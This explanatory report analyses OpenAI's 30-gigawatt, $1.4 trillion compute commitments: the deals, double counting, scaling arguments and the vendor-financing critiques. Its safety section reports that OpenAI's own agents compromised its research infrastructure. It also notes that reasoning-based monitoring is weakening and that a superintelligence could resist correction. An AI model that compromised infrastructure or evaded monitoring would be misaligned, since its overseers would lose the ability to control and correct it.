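# OpenAI's 2025 plan for 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion of AI computing power

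## What OpenAI announced, and how the total was reached

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, signed or announced agreements during 2025 with chipmakers, cloud companies and investors for the computing power its AI models need. By autumn the agreements had become hard to follow, partly because several of them covered the same buildings and the same chips. On October 28, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the confusion on a livestream from OpenAI (2025). He put the company's commitments at "a little bit over 30 gigawatts" and about $1.4 trillion, a "total financial obligation" that would fall due over "the next many years". He said OpenAI was comfortable with that sum, given the revenue growth it foresaw and its ability to raise capital.

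PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reported that Altman, in a post on X the next day, described the $1.4 trillion as a "total cost of ownership". That term ordinarily covers running equipment as well as buying it. In November he gave the period as eight years, according to The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay*. That averages $175 billion a year, though the early years would fall well below the average because the big chip deals deliver nothing before the second half of 2026. OpenAI uses the word "commitment" for both binding contracts and much looser agreements.

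### What a gigawatt measures, and what one costs

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips that train AI models and answer users' requests, together with the data centers that house, power and cool them. Companies measure it in gigawatts (billions of watts) of electrical power rather than by the number of chips, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. The power a facility can draw determines how much computing it can deliver, as Goldman (2025) explains in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*. OpenAI also forecasts its needs in gigawatts, according to *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*.

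Gigawatts are a rough measure of computing power. A gigawatt of chips made in 2028 should do far more computing than a gigawatt of chips made in 2025. OpenAI also uses the unit sometimes for buildings and sometimes for chips, and its announcements leave unclear whether a "gigawatt of chips" includes the power for cooling them.

Goldman writes that a one-gigawatt site needs enough substations, cooling and transmission to serve nearly a million homes, and that until recently the largest cloud companies' facilities topped out at a few hundred megawatts. The Information reported that OpenAI had 0.23 gigawatts at the start of 2024 and expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4. Thirty gigawatts is more than twelve times the 2025 figure. *Altman’s AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* (Denning, 2025) equates 250 gigawatts with roughly a third of peak American electricity demand, which makes 30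 gigawatts about 4 percent of it.

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt are fairly close. Seetharaman (2025), in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, gives a capital cost of more than $40 billion per gigawatt. Citi analysts, in a news story reposted by SemiWiki, estimate $50 billion for computing hardware, energy infrastructure and construction. Most of the money goes to hardware. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz uses a benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt for custom chips and the equipment around them.

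Altman's figures work out to about $47 billion per gigawatt ($1.4 trillion divided by 30). That seems low for a total cost of ownership, which should be higher than the estimates above because it covers years of electricity and upkeep as well as building and equipping a data center. OpenAI's agreement with the cloud company Oracle exceeds $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 gigawatts, or about $67 billion per gigawatt. For the average to be $47 billion, other gigawatts must cost much less. OpenAI has not published its calculations, but it may expect prices to fall, or it may have counted only part of the cost of some deals.

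### The deals of 2025

| Date | Partner | Size | What the partner supplies | Start | Legal status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle, MGX) | $500 billion over four years; later also given as 10 GW | Money and data centers | Construction already under way in Texas | Stated intention |
| March to September | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Rented data center capacity | 2025 | Contracts |
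| July 22 | Oracle | 4.5 GW; over $300 billion in five years | Data centers, run as a cloud service | No date given | Agreement |
| September 22 | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Chips and systems | Second half of 2026 | Letter of intent |
| September 23 | Oracle and SoftBank | Five sites, taking Stargate to nearly 7 GW | Data centers | SoftBank's sites within 18 months | Choice of sites, partly under the July agreement |
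| October 6 | AMD | 6 GW | Chips | Second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement |
| October 13 | Broadcom | 10 GW | Racks of chips that OpenAI designs | Second half of 2026, complete by end of 2029 | Term sheet |
| October 28 | Microsoft | $250 billion | Azure cloud services | No date given | Definitive agreement |
| November 3 | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Cloud services on Nvidia chips | At once | Agreement, signed after Altman gave the total |

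Stargate began as a separate company. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion of it "immediately". SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners were still finalizing definitive agreements, and the announcement included no figure in gigawatts. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) used the name more broadly, for the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". This includes its work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave (a company that rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips) and some of its cloud services from Microsoft. The same text restates the January pledge as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts.

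The July agreement with Oracle is the largest part of Stargate with a published price, although OpenAI did not publish the price, $300 billion, until September. Outsiders still disagree about the annual payments. Tunguz puts them at $60 billion for five years, which matches the published price, while *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* puts them at $30 billion.

Nvidia's deal was as large as any of the chip deals, but it was the least firm. On September 22 OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent, which is a signed, usually non-binding statement that two parties plan to make a deal. It covered at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. The companies looked forward to settling the details "in the coming weeks". Two months later Nvidia told investors in its quarterly report that there was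 "no assurance" of definitive agreements, as Newsio's *Nvidia says there’s ‘no assurance’ of final agreement with OpenAI* (2025) recounts. On December 2 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, was asked at a conference how much of the 10 gigawatts the company had locked in. She replied, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement," Fortune (2025) reported.

The day after the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI (2025) named five new Stargate sites. Oracle would develop three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location later revealed to be in Wisconsin. These three and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the first Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts. OpenAI and SoftBank would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, which could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. OpenAI put Stargate's total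 at nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion of investment in three years.

Much of the announcement repeated the July agreement, with the sites' locations added. Its parts add up to more than the stated total. The new sites and the expansion alone come to 7 gigawatts, without counting the existing Abilene campus's 1.2 gigawatts or any capacity from CoreWeave. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the parts are the maximum the sites "can deliver", while the total includes only the capacity OpenAI had planned.

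The two chip deals of October are not equally firm. On October 6, OpenAI (2025) announced a definitive agreement with AMD, Nvidia's rival, for 6 gigawatts of chips over several generations, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares that takes effect in stages as OpenAI buys more chips. The companies did not state a price for the chips, though AMD's finance chief spoke of "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

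A week later OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design 10 gigawatts of chips and develop and deploy them with Broadcom, a maker of chips and networking equipment. The two companies already had long-standing agreements to develop and supply the chips. For the racks that hold them, they had signed a term sheet, which outlines the main terms and normally precedes a full contract. Neither company gave a price.

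Microsoft's deal came on the same day as Altman's statement. In a new agreement, OpenAI (2025) "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", Azure being Microsoft's cloud business. The companies did not give the capacity in gigawatts or an end date. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business, and within a week OpenAI used that freedom to sign a deal with Amazon. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) describes the $38 billion as a minimum. That amount is too small to show in a total rounded to "about $1.4 trillion". According to OpenAI (2025), the deal buys access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centers, with all the capacity due before the end of 2026. Amazon widened the arrangement in February 2026 to include 2 gigawatts of its own Trainium chips.

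### Why the deals cannot simply be added

In September, Newsio (2025) added Nvidia's 10 gigawatts to Stargate's 7 and, at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, put the total cost at $850 billion. This sum may count some capacity twice, because Nvidia's chips have to be installed in data centers, which may be Stargate's. At Abilene, for example, Oracle installs Nvidia's chips in a Stargate building, and OpenAI uses them through Oracle's cloud. The same gigawatt there could appear in the totals for Stargate, Oracle and Nvidia.

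It is unclear how much of Nvidia's 10 gigawatts overlaps with Stargate in this way. OpenAI wrote that the Nvidia partnership "complements" its work with Oracle, SoftBank and the other Stargate partners, and that Nvidia's investment would support data center and power capacity, so some of the 10 gigawatts may well be in new buildings. But Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, a critic's account, objects that OpenAI had not explained where those data centers were, who would build them or who would pay. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Broadcom's chips, which will go into "OpenAI's facilities and partner data centers" at unspecified locations.

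The dollar figures overlap in the same way. ARY News' *OpenAI signs $38 bn infrastructure deal with cloud giant AWS* repeats an estimate of about $1 trillion in deals for the year. The estimate lists Oracle's $300 billion alongside Stargate's $500 billion, although OpenAI counts the Oracle sites as part of Stargate.

The three chip deals come to 26 gigawatts, but the buildings that OpenAI had announced would hold about half of those chips, even on generous assumptions. The American sites it had named by September come to about 7 gigawatts. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* also lists one-gigawatt projects in India and the United Arab Emirates and a much smaller one in Britain. The $250 billion Microsoft deal has no gigawatts attached, but at Oracle's price it would buy a little under 4.

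### What OpenAI disclosed about the $1.4 trillion

On the livestream, Altman listed AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank and "many others" as partners in the buildout, but gave no amount for any of them. None of the deals in the table is with Google. Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025), which summarizes an Axios report, confirms that the total included the announced deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle. OpenAI did not disclose how it divided the money between partners, how it treated the overlaps or what share of the total was binding.

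If OpenAI included the Nvidia deal and counted each chip deal at full size, 20 of its 30 "committed" gigawatts rested on a letter of intent and a term sheet.

By October 28, three suppliers had contracts with a public price: Oracle at $300 billion, Microsoft at $250 billion and CoreWeave at $22 billion. If the $1.4 trillion total includes all three, they account for about $570 billion, or some 40 percent of it. No published contract price accounts for the remaining $830 billion or so.

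An estimate by Citi's analysts suggests how OpenAI might have reached its figure. They multiplied the 26 gigawatts in the chip deals by $50 billion per gigawatt and got $1.3 trillion by 2030. This avoids double counting, because the $50 billion already includes the building around the chips and the cloud contracts aren't added separately. The same method gives $1.5 trillion for 30 gigawatts, which is close enough to Altman's $1.4 trillion to suggest that OpenAI did something similar, though it doesn't prove it.

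Tunguz went supplier by supplier and reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035:

| Supplier | Tunguz's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | His estimate, at $35 billion per GW |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Published price |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Published price |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI |
| AMD | $90 billion | Revenue that he attributes to AMD's announcement |
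| Amazon | $38 billion | Published price |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | Reported contracts |

The tally is useful mainly because readers can check its method, which has several problems. The Nvidia entry counts money that Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, not what OpenAI would spend on Nvidia's chips. The $90 billion for AMD does not appear in the two companies' joint announcement. The implied prices also vary oddly, from $35 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom to $15 billion for AMD and $10 billion for Nvidia. At $35 billion per gigawatt throughout, the three chip deals would cost $910 billion instead of $540 billion, and the tally would rise to about $1.5 trillion. But that would worsen the double counting, since some of those chips would presumably sit in data centers that Oracle or Microsoft rents to OpenAI.

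Tunguz also leaves out SoftBank's sites and includes Amazon, which had not yet signed when Altman spoke. Without Amazon, the tally is $1.11 trillion, nearly $300 billion short of Altman's total. Tunguz calls the yearly breakdown "just a guess" and gives his estimates a margin of error of 30 to 50 percent, so the gap is within that margin. The tally, based on public information, makes a total above $1 trillion plausible but cannot confirm $1.4 trillion.

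### A gigawatt a week

On the same livestream, Altman described a much larger ambition, which several headlines conflated with the 30-gigawatt plan. He said OpenAI would like to build an "infrastructure factory" that could produce one gigawatt of compute a week, at a cost of about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life.

A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year. At the hoped-for price of $20 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $1.04 trillion a year, which is the source of the "$1 trillion a year" in Slashdot's headline. At the $47 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's existing commitments, it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year. Altman said that reaching the lower price would take a great deal of innovation, including robots that help build data centers, but Seetharaman notes that he did not explain how costs would fall that far.

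At that pace, OpenAI would add its full 30-gigawatt commitment in about seven months. It would add 250 gigawatts, the capacity Altman had reportedly told employees he wanted by 2033, in just under five years.

None of this is part of the $1.4 trillion. Altman said of the goal of a gigawatt a week that "we're not committing to this yet", and that OpenAI would not have the money to begin for some time.

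## Why OpenAI says it needs this much

OpenAI's executives have defended the buildout in essays, interviews and company posts since September 2025, and the case has changed little. It has four premises:

1. More compute makes better models.
2. Better models attract more use, and more use brings in more revenue.
3. Data centers take years to build, so OpenAI must order them long before it needs them.
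4. Having too little compute is a greater risk than having too much.

If all four hold, OpenAI should order far more than it can use or pay for today.

Altman made the most ambitious case on his blog in September 2025. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of compute would have to pick one. He added, "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He offered no calculation linking 10 gigawatts to either result. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". In October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for the deals. He called the spending a "company scale bet" and said "We will find out" whether it was the right decision.

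OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) combines the first two premises into a loop the company calls a flywheel, in which compute improves the models, better models bring more use, and revenue from that use pays for more compute.

### Does more compute make better models?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, that "there's no bend in the scaling laws." Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and use more data and computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *An Alien Mind*. He describes new algorithms as "discoveries along the path of scaling", which tend to come to those who have the most compute.

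In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is perplexity, calculated on text the model has never seen. A researcher notes the probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word), averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raises the base of the logarithm to that average. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

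In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell about 2 percent a year and then about 14 percent a year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

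The slow years complicate OpenAI's argument, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

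Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, and reasoning models such as o3 have added to the demand for chips because they use more compute on every answer, working through a problem at length before replying. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with any acceleration in capabilities.

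The causes of the 2026 jump are no easier to separate. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of spare compute for expansion. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not insist on it. If it is right, extra compute was of limited use for pretraining until OpenAI improved its methods.

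Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the causes by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 as much compute as one in 2019 to get the same result.

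But their largest training runs used only 10^19 operations, and small runs can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements that do little at small scale help a great deal at large scale. In Davidson's invented example, a design that saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. A developer without the larger computer might never learn that the design was worth using. Pachocki makes a similar point.

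So computing power looks necessary for improving the most advanced AI models, and probably for finding better methods too. The evidence does not show that computing power is enough on its own, or that twelve times the gigawatts would bring a proportionate improvement.

### Do efficiency gains reduce the need?

Brockman told Goldman that ten times the compute might not bring ten times the revenue, "but I don't think we would be that far". His claim assumes customers will buy whatever OpenAI can supply. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI would need so many chips if each one can do more work, a question that became more pressing in 2026.

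In *Building abundant intelligence*, published on July 31, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the company's newest models, helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models to users, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. The model also helped make token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. On a public set of reasoning puzzles, better handling of the model's earlier work raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80 percent and its Terra model by 20 percent.

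A 20 percent cut in cost lets the same hardware serve 25 percent more work. If the 15 percent gain is separate, the two together raise that to about 44 percent. That is useful but small compared with a plan to multiply capacity more than twelvefold. The sixfold saving on the puzzles would matter far more if it carried over to ordinary work, but one benchmark is not enough to show that it does.

Whether savings like these reduce the need for data centers depends on how customers respond to lower prices. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Friar expects the same of AI: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." Luna's price fell to a fifth of what it was, so customers must buy five times as many tokens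 for OpenAI's revenue from the model to stay level. If the cost of serving each token had fallen by only 20 percent, serving five times as many would take four times the compute. Friar gives no sales figures from after the price cut, which was a day old when she wrote.

She does report that six months after signing up, people send about 50 percent more messages a day, and that OpenAI's models reach more than a billion users. Both figures suggest growing demand, though neither shows that lower prices caused it. Use has grown most inside OpenAI, where by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay. Those researchers don't pay the bill, so their use is a poor guide to what customers will buy.

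On this evidence Jevons's effect is plausible for AI, and OpenAI has not yet shown that it is large enough to fill 30 gigawatts.

### Ordering early, and the risk of too little

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Altman told Stratechery that electricity, buildings, power equipment, chip factories and paying customers all have to be ready together, and any one of them can delay the rest. OpenAI adds that infrastructure "must be planned years before it is needed", while models and demand change much faster.

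But a long lead time also means ordering on a forecast, which is a reason for caution. The lead time justifies reserving capacity early, but not necessarily promising to pay for it whatever happens. OpenAI's looser 2025 agreements with Nvidia and Broadcom are consistent with reserving capacity without such a promise.

OpenAI's case depends most on the fourth premise, that the risk of having too little compute outweighs the risk of having too much. Altman argued this in an X post reported in AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025), writing that shortages were already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit products and delay features.

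Businesses that must order stock before they know demand face the same problem. The standard solution is to keep ordering until the chance that the order covers demand reaches *u* / (*u* + *o*), where *u* is the profit lost on each unit the buyer is short and *o* is the loss on each unit left over. If a missing gigawatt costs OpenAI three times as much as an idle one, it should build until it is 75 percent sure of having enough. Altman is in effect claiming that *u* is larger than *o*, though he gave no figure for either.

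The formula also assumes that the buyer can survive a bad guess. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion, against commitments averaging $175 billion a year. A shortage would lose it customers, but a large enough surplus could bankrupt it. Altman accepted that possibility in the same post: "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". His argument for overbuilding is reasonable when the surplus is modest, but much weaker for a bet of this size.

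By mid-2026 OpenAI was describing its plan differently. In April the company still wrote that the only responsible way to meet demand was "to build more compute, faster". Three months later Friar, its finance chief, wrote that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" but to add the right capacity at the right time, "against credible demand", with technical and commercial milestones helping to decide when each project goes ahead. In September, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) named "capital discipline" as the way to sustain growth. Some of the contrast is that a finance chief talks differently from a founder. But a company that waits for credible demand risks running short of compute, which Altman had called the greater risk.

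### The automated researcher

OpenAI wants the compute for research as well as for serving customers. On the October 2025 livestream, it set two research goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*: an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and warned that OpenAI might "totally fail". If AI can do AI research, a company with more chips can in effect employ more researchers, and their work can produce better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

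OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is a model that works through a task with some independence. The figure counts the hours OpenAI's agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without accomplishing much. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes the figure as three days of research output.

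The agents still needed supervision. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. It adds that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease, which would strengthen the case for the buildout.

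### If the plan works

Safety critics worry about what happens if OpenAI succeeds, whereas most critics of the spending worry that the company won't earn it back. The more likely OpenAI's premises are to be true, the stronger the safety objection becomes. If compute does drive progress and automated researchers speed it up, 30 gigawatts may produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a few years. Methods for making such a system follow human intentions, and for detecting when it doesn't, may not improve as quickly. In that case, people could lose control of a system that can resist correction, and they might not get a second chance.

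OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki says "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and he says this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down.

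In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its model Astra, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out how little the restriction changed the total in use. OpenAI is unlikely to let chips it has already paid for sit idle, and a larger buildout would give it more chips to use.

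Pachocki's best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, which isn't quite right, because rivals may build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But the argument would be much weaker if the leading labs agreed to slow down.

### Limits on superintelligence

OpenAI proposed the beginnings of such an agreement on November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman ask labs to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared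 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, yet they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The proposal is unfinished. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify an initial limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. It suggests perplexity as the measure. Kaplan (2026), writing for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning at all. A cap on perplexity would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly equal. It would also encourage labs to put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

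Limits on how capable a model may be are compatible in principle with the buildout, because a lab could still run permitted models for a billion people. Altman's tutors would need chips for that. Safety work also uses compute, and The Next Web puts the extra compute for OpenAI's monitoring at 20 percent. How much of the 30 gigawatts OpenAI could still use under a limit depends on how it divides them between training new models and running existing ones, and it did not give that split with the total.

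Altman was confident in the $1.4 trillion plan partly because he expected models to keep improving. If a safety limit held back the next model, it would delay the revenue he expects from that model, but OpenAI would still owe payments under any binding contracts. That would give OpenAI a strong financial reason to decide that its safeguards were good enough.

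## The objection that suppliers are funding their own customer

Two of OpenAI's chip suppliers offered to help it pay. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and AMD offered it up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. Critics called these arrangements circular, and some compared them to the deals that hurt telecom equipment makers after 2000.

### Vendor financing, circular financing and sham sales

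Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, a practice called vendor financing. A carmaker's finance arm lends to people who buy its cars, and aircraft makers sometimes guarantee airlines' loans. This usually works well if the buyer wants the product and can repay out of income that doesn't come from the supplier.

In circular financing, money that a supplier puts into a customer returns to the supplier as sales. A carmaker's loan to a buyer is circular in this narrow sense, but the buyer repays it from wages. Circular financing becomes dangerous when the customer can keep buying only if the supplier, or new investors impressed by the sales, put in more money.

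Sham sales are fraud. Around 2001, the telecom company Qwest swapped network capacity with other carriers, including some that neither side needed, and booked its half of the swaps as revenue. OpenAI's deals are different because the chips are real, OpenAI wants to use them, and the companies announced the main terms.

Critics argue that the deals are risky even without fraud. A comment piece reposted as Briefly's *Stargate isn't big enough yet to make OpenAI-AMD-Nvidia work* describes Nvidia's pledge as "the GPU giant scratching its own back", since Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Oracle, which rent them to OpenAI. Sales that Nvidia partly pays for look the same in its accounts as other sales, so investors may overestimate demand and lend or build too much. The deals also link the companies' losses. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a large customer and the value of its OpenAI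 shares.

### The telecom precedent

In the late 1990s Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, lent heavily to new phone and internet carriers so they could buy its products. By late 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its revenue targets.

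OpenAI resembles Winstar in one important way. It spends more than it earns and needs investors' money to keep going, so a supplier that finances it also depends on those investors.

The comparison with Lucent fails mainly because Nvidia is financially stronger. Lucent was short of cash when its customers stopped paying. Nvidia could absorb the loss of its whole OpenAI investment. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company made a profit of roughly $43 billion in a single quarter. OpenAI also had more users than its chips could serve, whereas many of the new telecom carriers had built networks before they had enough customers to use them.

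By late 2026, though, Nvidia's promises were no longer small next to its sales. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees at $118 billion. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July, a rate of about $385 billion a year. The guarantees equal about 31 percent of annual revenue, slightly more than Lucent's loans did. They are much safer for Nvidia than the loans were for Lucent, because Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong and most of the guarantees have not yet taken effect.

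### One $10 billion stage of Nvidia's investment

According to OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia was to invest its $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". Over 10 gigawatts, that averages about $10 billion each, though the companies did not say the stages would be equal.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. One stage would then work like this:

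1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion in cash and receives OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI, or a cloud company that rents to it, spends $35 billion on Nvidia's equipment.
3. Nvidia books $35 billion of revenue. Its own $10 billion could account for 29 percent of that, and the other $25 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers, investors or lenders.
4. Somebody also has to find $15 billion to $25 billion for the building, power and cooling.

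So Nvidia's money would have covered less than a third of its own sales and less than a fifth of the cost of the whole project. That undercuts the simpler version of the objection, that suppliers are just being paid with their own money.

The stage looks even better for Nvidia. At the time, it kept a little over 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so $35 billion of equipment cost it around $10 billion to make. Even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would still be about $15 billion ahead on that gigawatt before other expenses. Most of the risk would fall on whoever supplied the remaining $40 billion to $50 billion, and Nvidia's investment might encourage them to put that money in.

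### How AMD's warrant works

ABI Research notes that AMD's deal gives OpenAI a stake in AMD, whereas Nvidia takes a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI receives no cash from AMD and has to buy chips before it gets the stake.

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. According to AMD's filing with the American securities regulator, OpenAI gains the right to buy the first batch after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. To get the last batch, OpenAI must purchase six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets that rises to $600. OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones as well (AMD, 2025).

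At $600 the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. This works like a rebate, because OpenAI pays for the chips and later gets part of the money back in shares it can sell. The size of the rebate depends on the price of the chips, which AMD has not published. If AMD charged the $35 billion per gigawatt that Huang gave for Nvidia's equipment, the rebate would be 46 percent. If Tunguz's estimate of $90 billion for the whole order were right, the shares would be worth more than the chips, which suggests that his estimate is too low. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expects "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from a near-identical deal with Meta.

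The rebate was worth much less when the companies agreed to it. AMD's shares had been trading at about $165, so the full 160 million would have been worth about $26 billion. The share price rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement. AMD's other shareholders pay for the rebate, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. This deal is partly circular too, because news of OpenAI's orders raises the value of the shares AMD gives it for ordering.

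Almost certainly, none of the shares had vested by late November 2026. Scott (2026) reports in *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock For Pocket Change* that AMD did not expect either customer's warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of November 18. AMD's share price passed $600 at one point, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but the shares cannot vest without the deliveries, even at a high price. By November 23 the price had fallen to $453.46. That day AMD registered the shares for resale, which would let OpenAI sell them on the open market once they vest.

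AMD has begun to record the cost of its OpenAI and Meta warrants, taking a $1.1 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter of 2026 as it began shipping MI450 chips, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Colliander (2026) explains in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD revalues the warrants each quarter, mainly by its share price, so the recorded cost rises with the share price. AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when the warrants will start to vest.

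### The companies' replies

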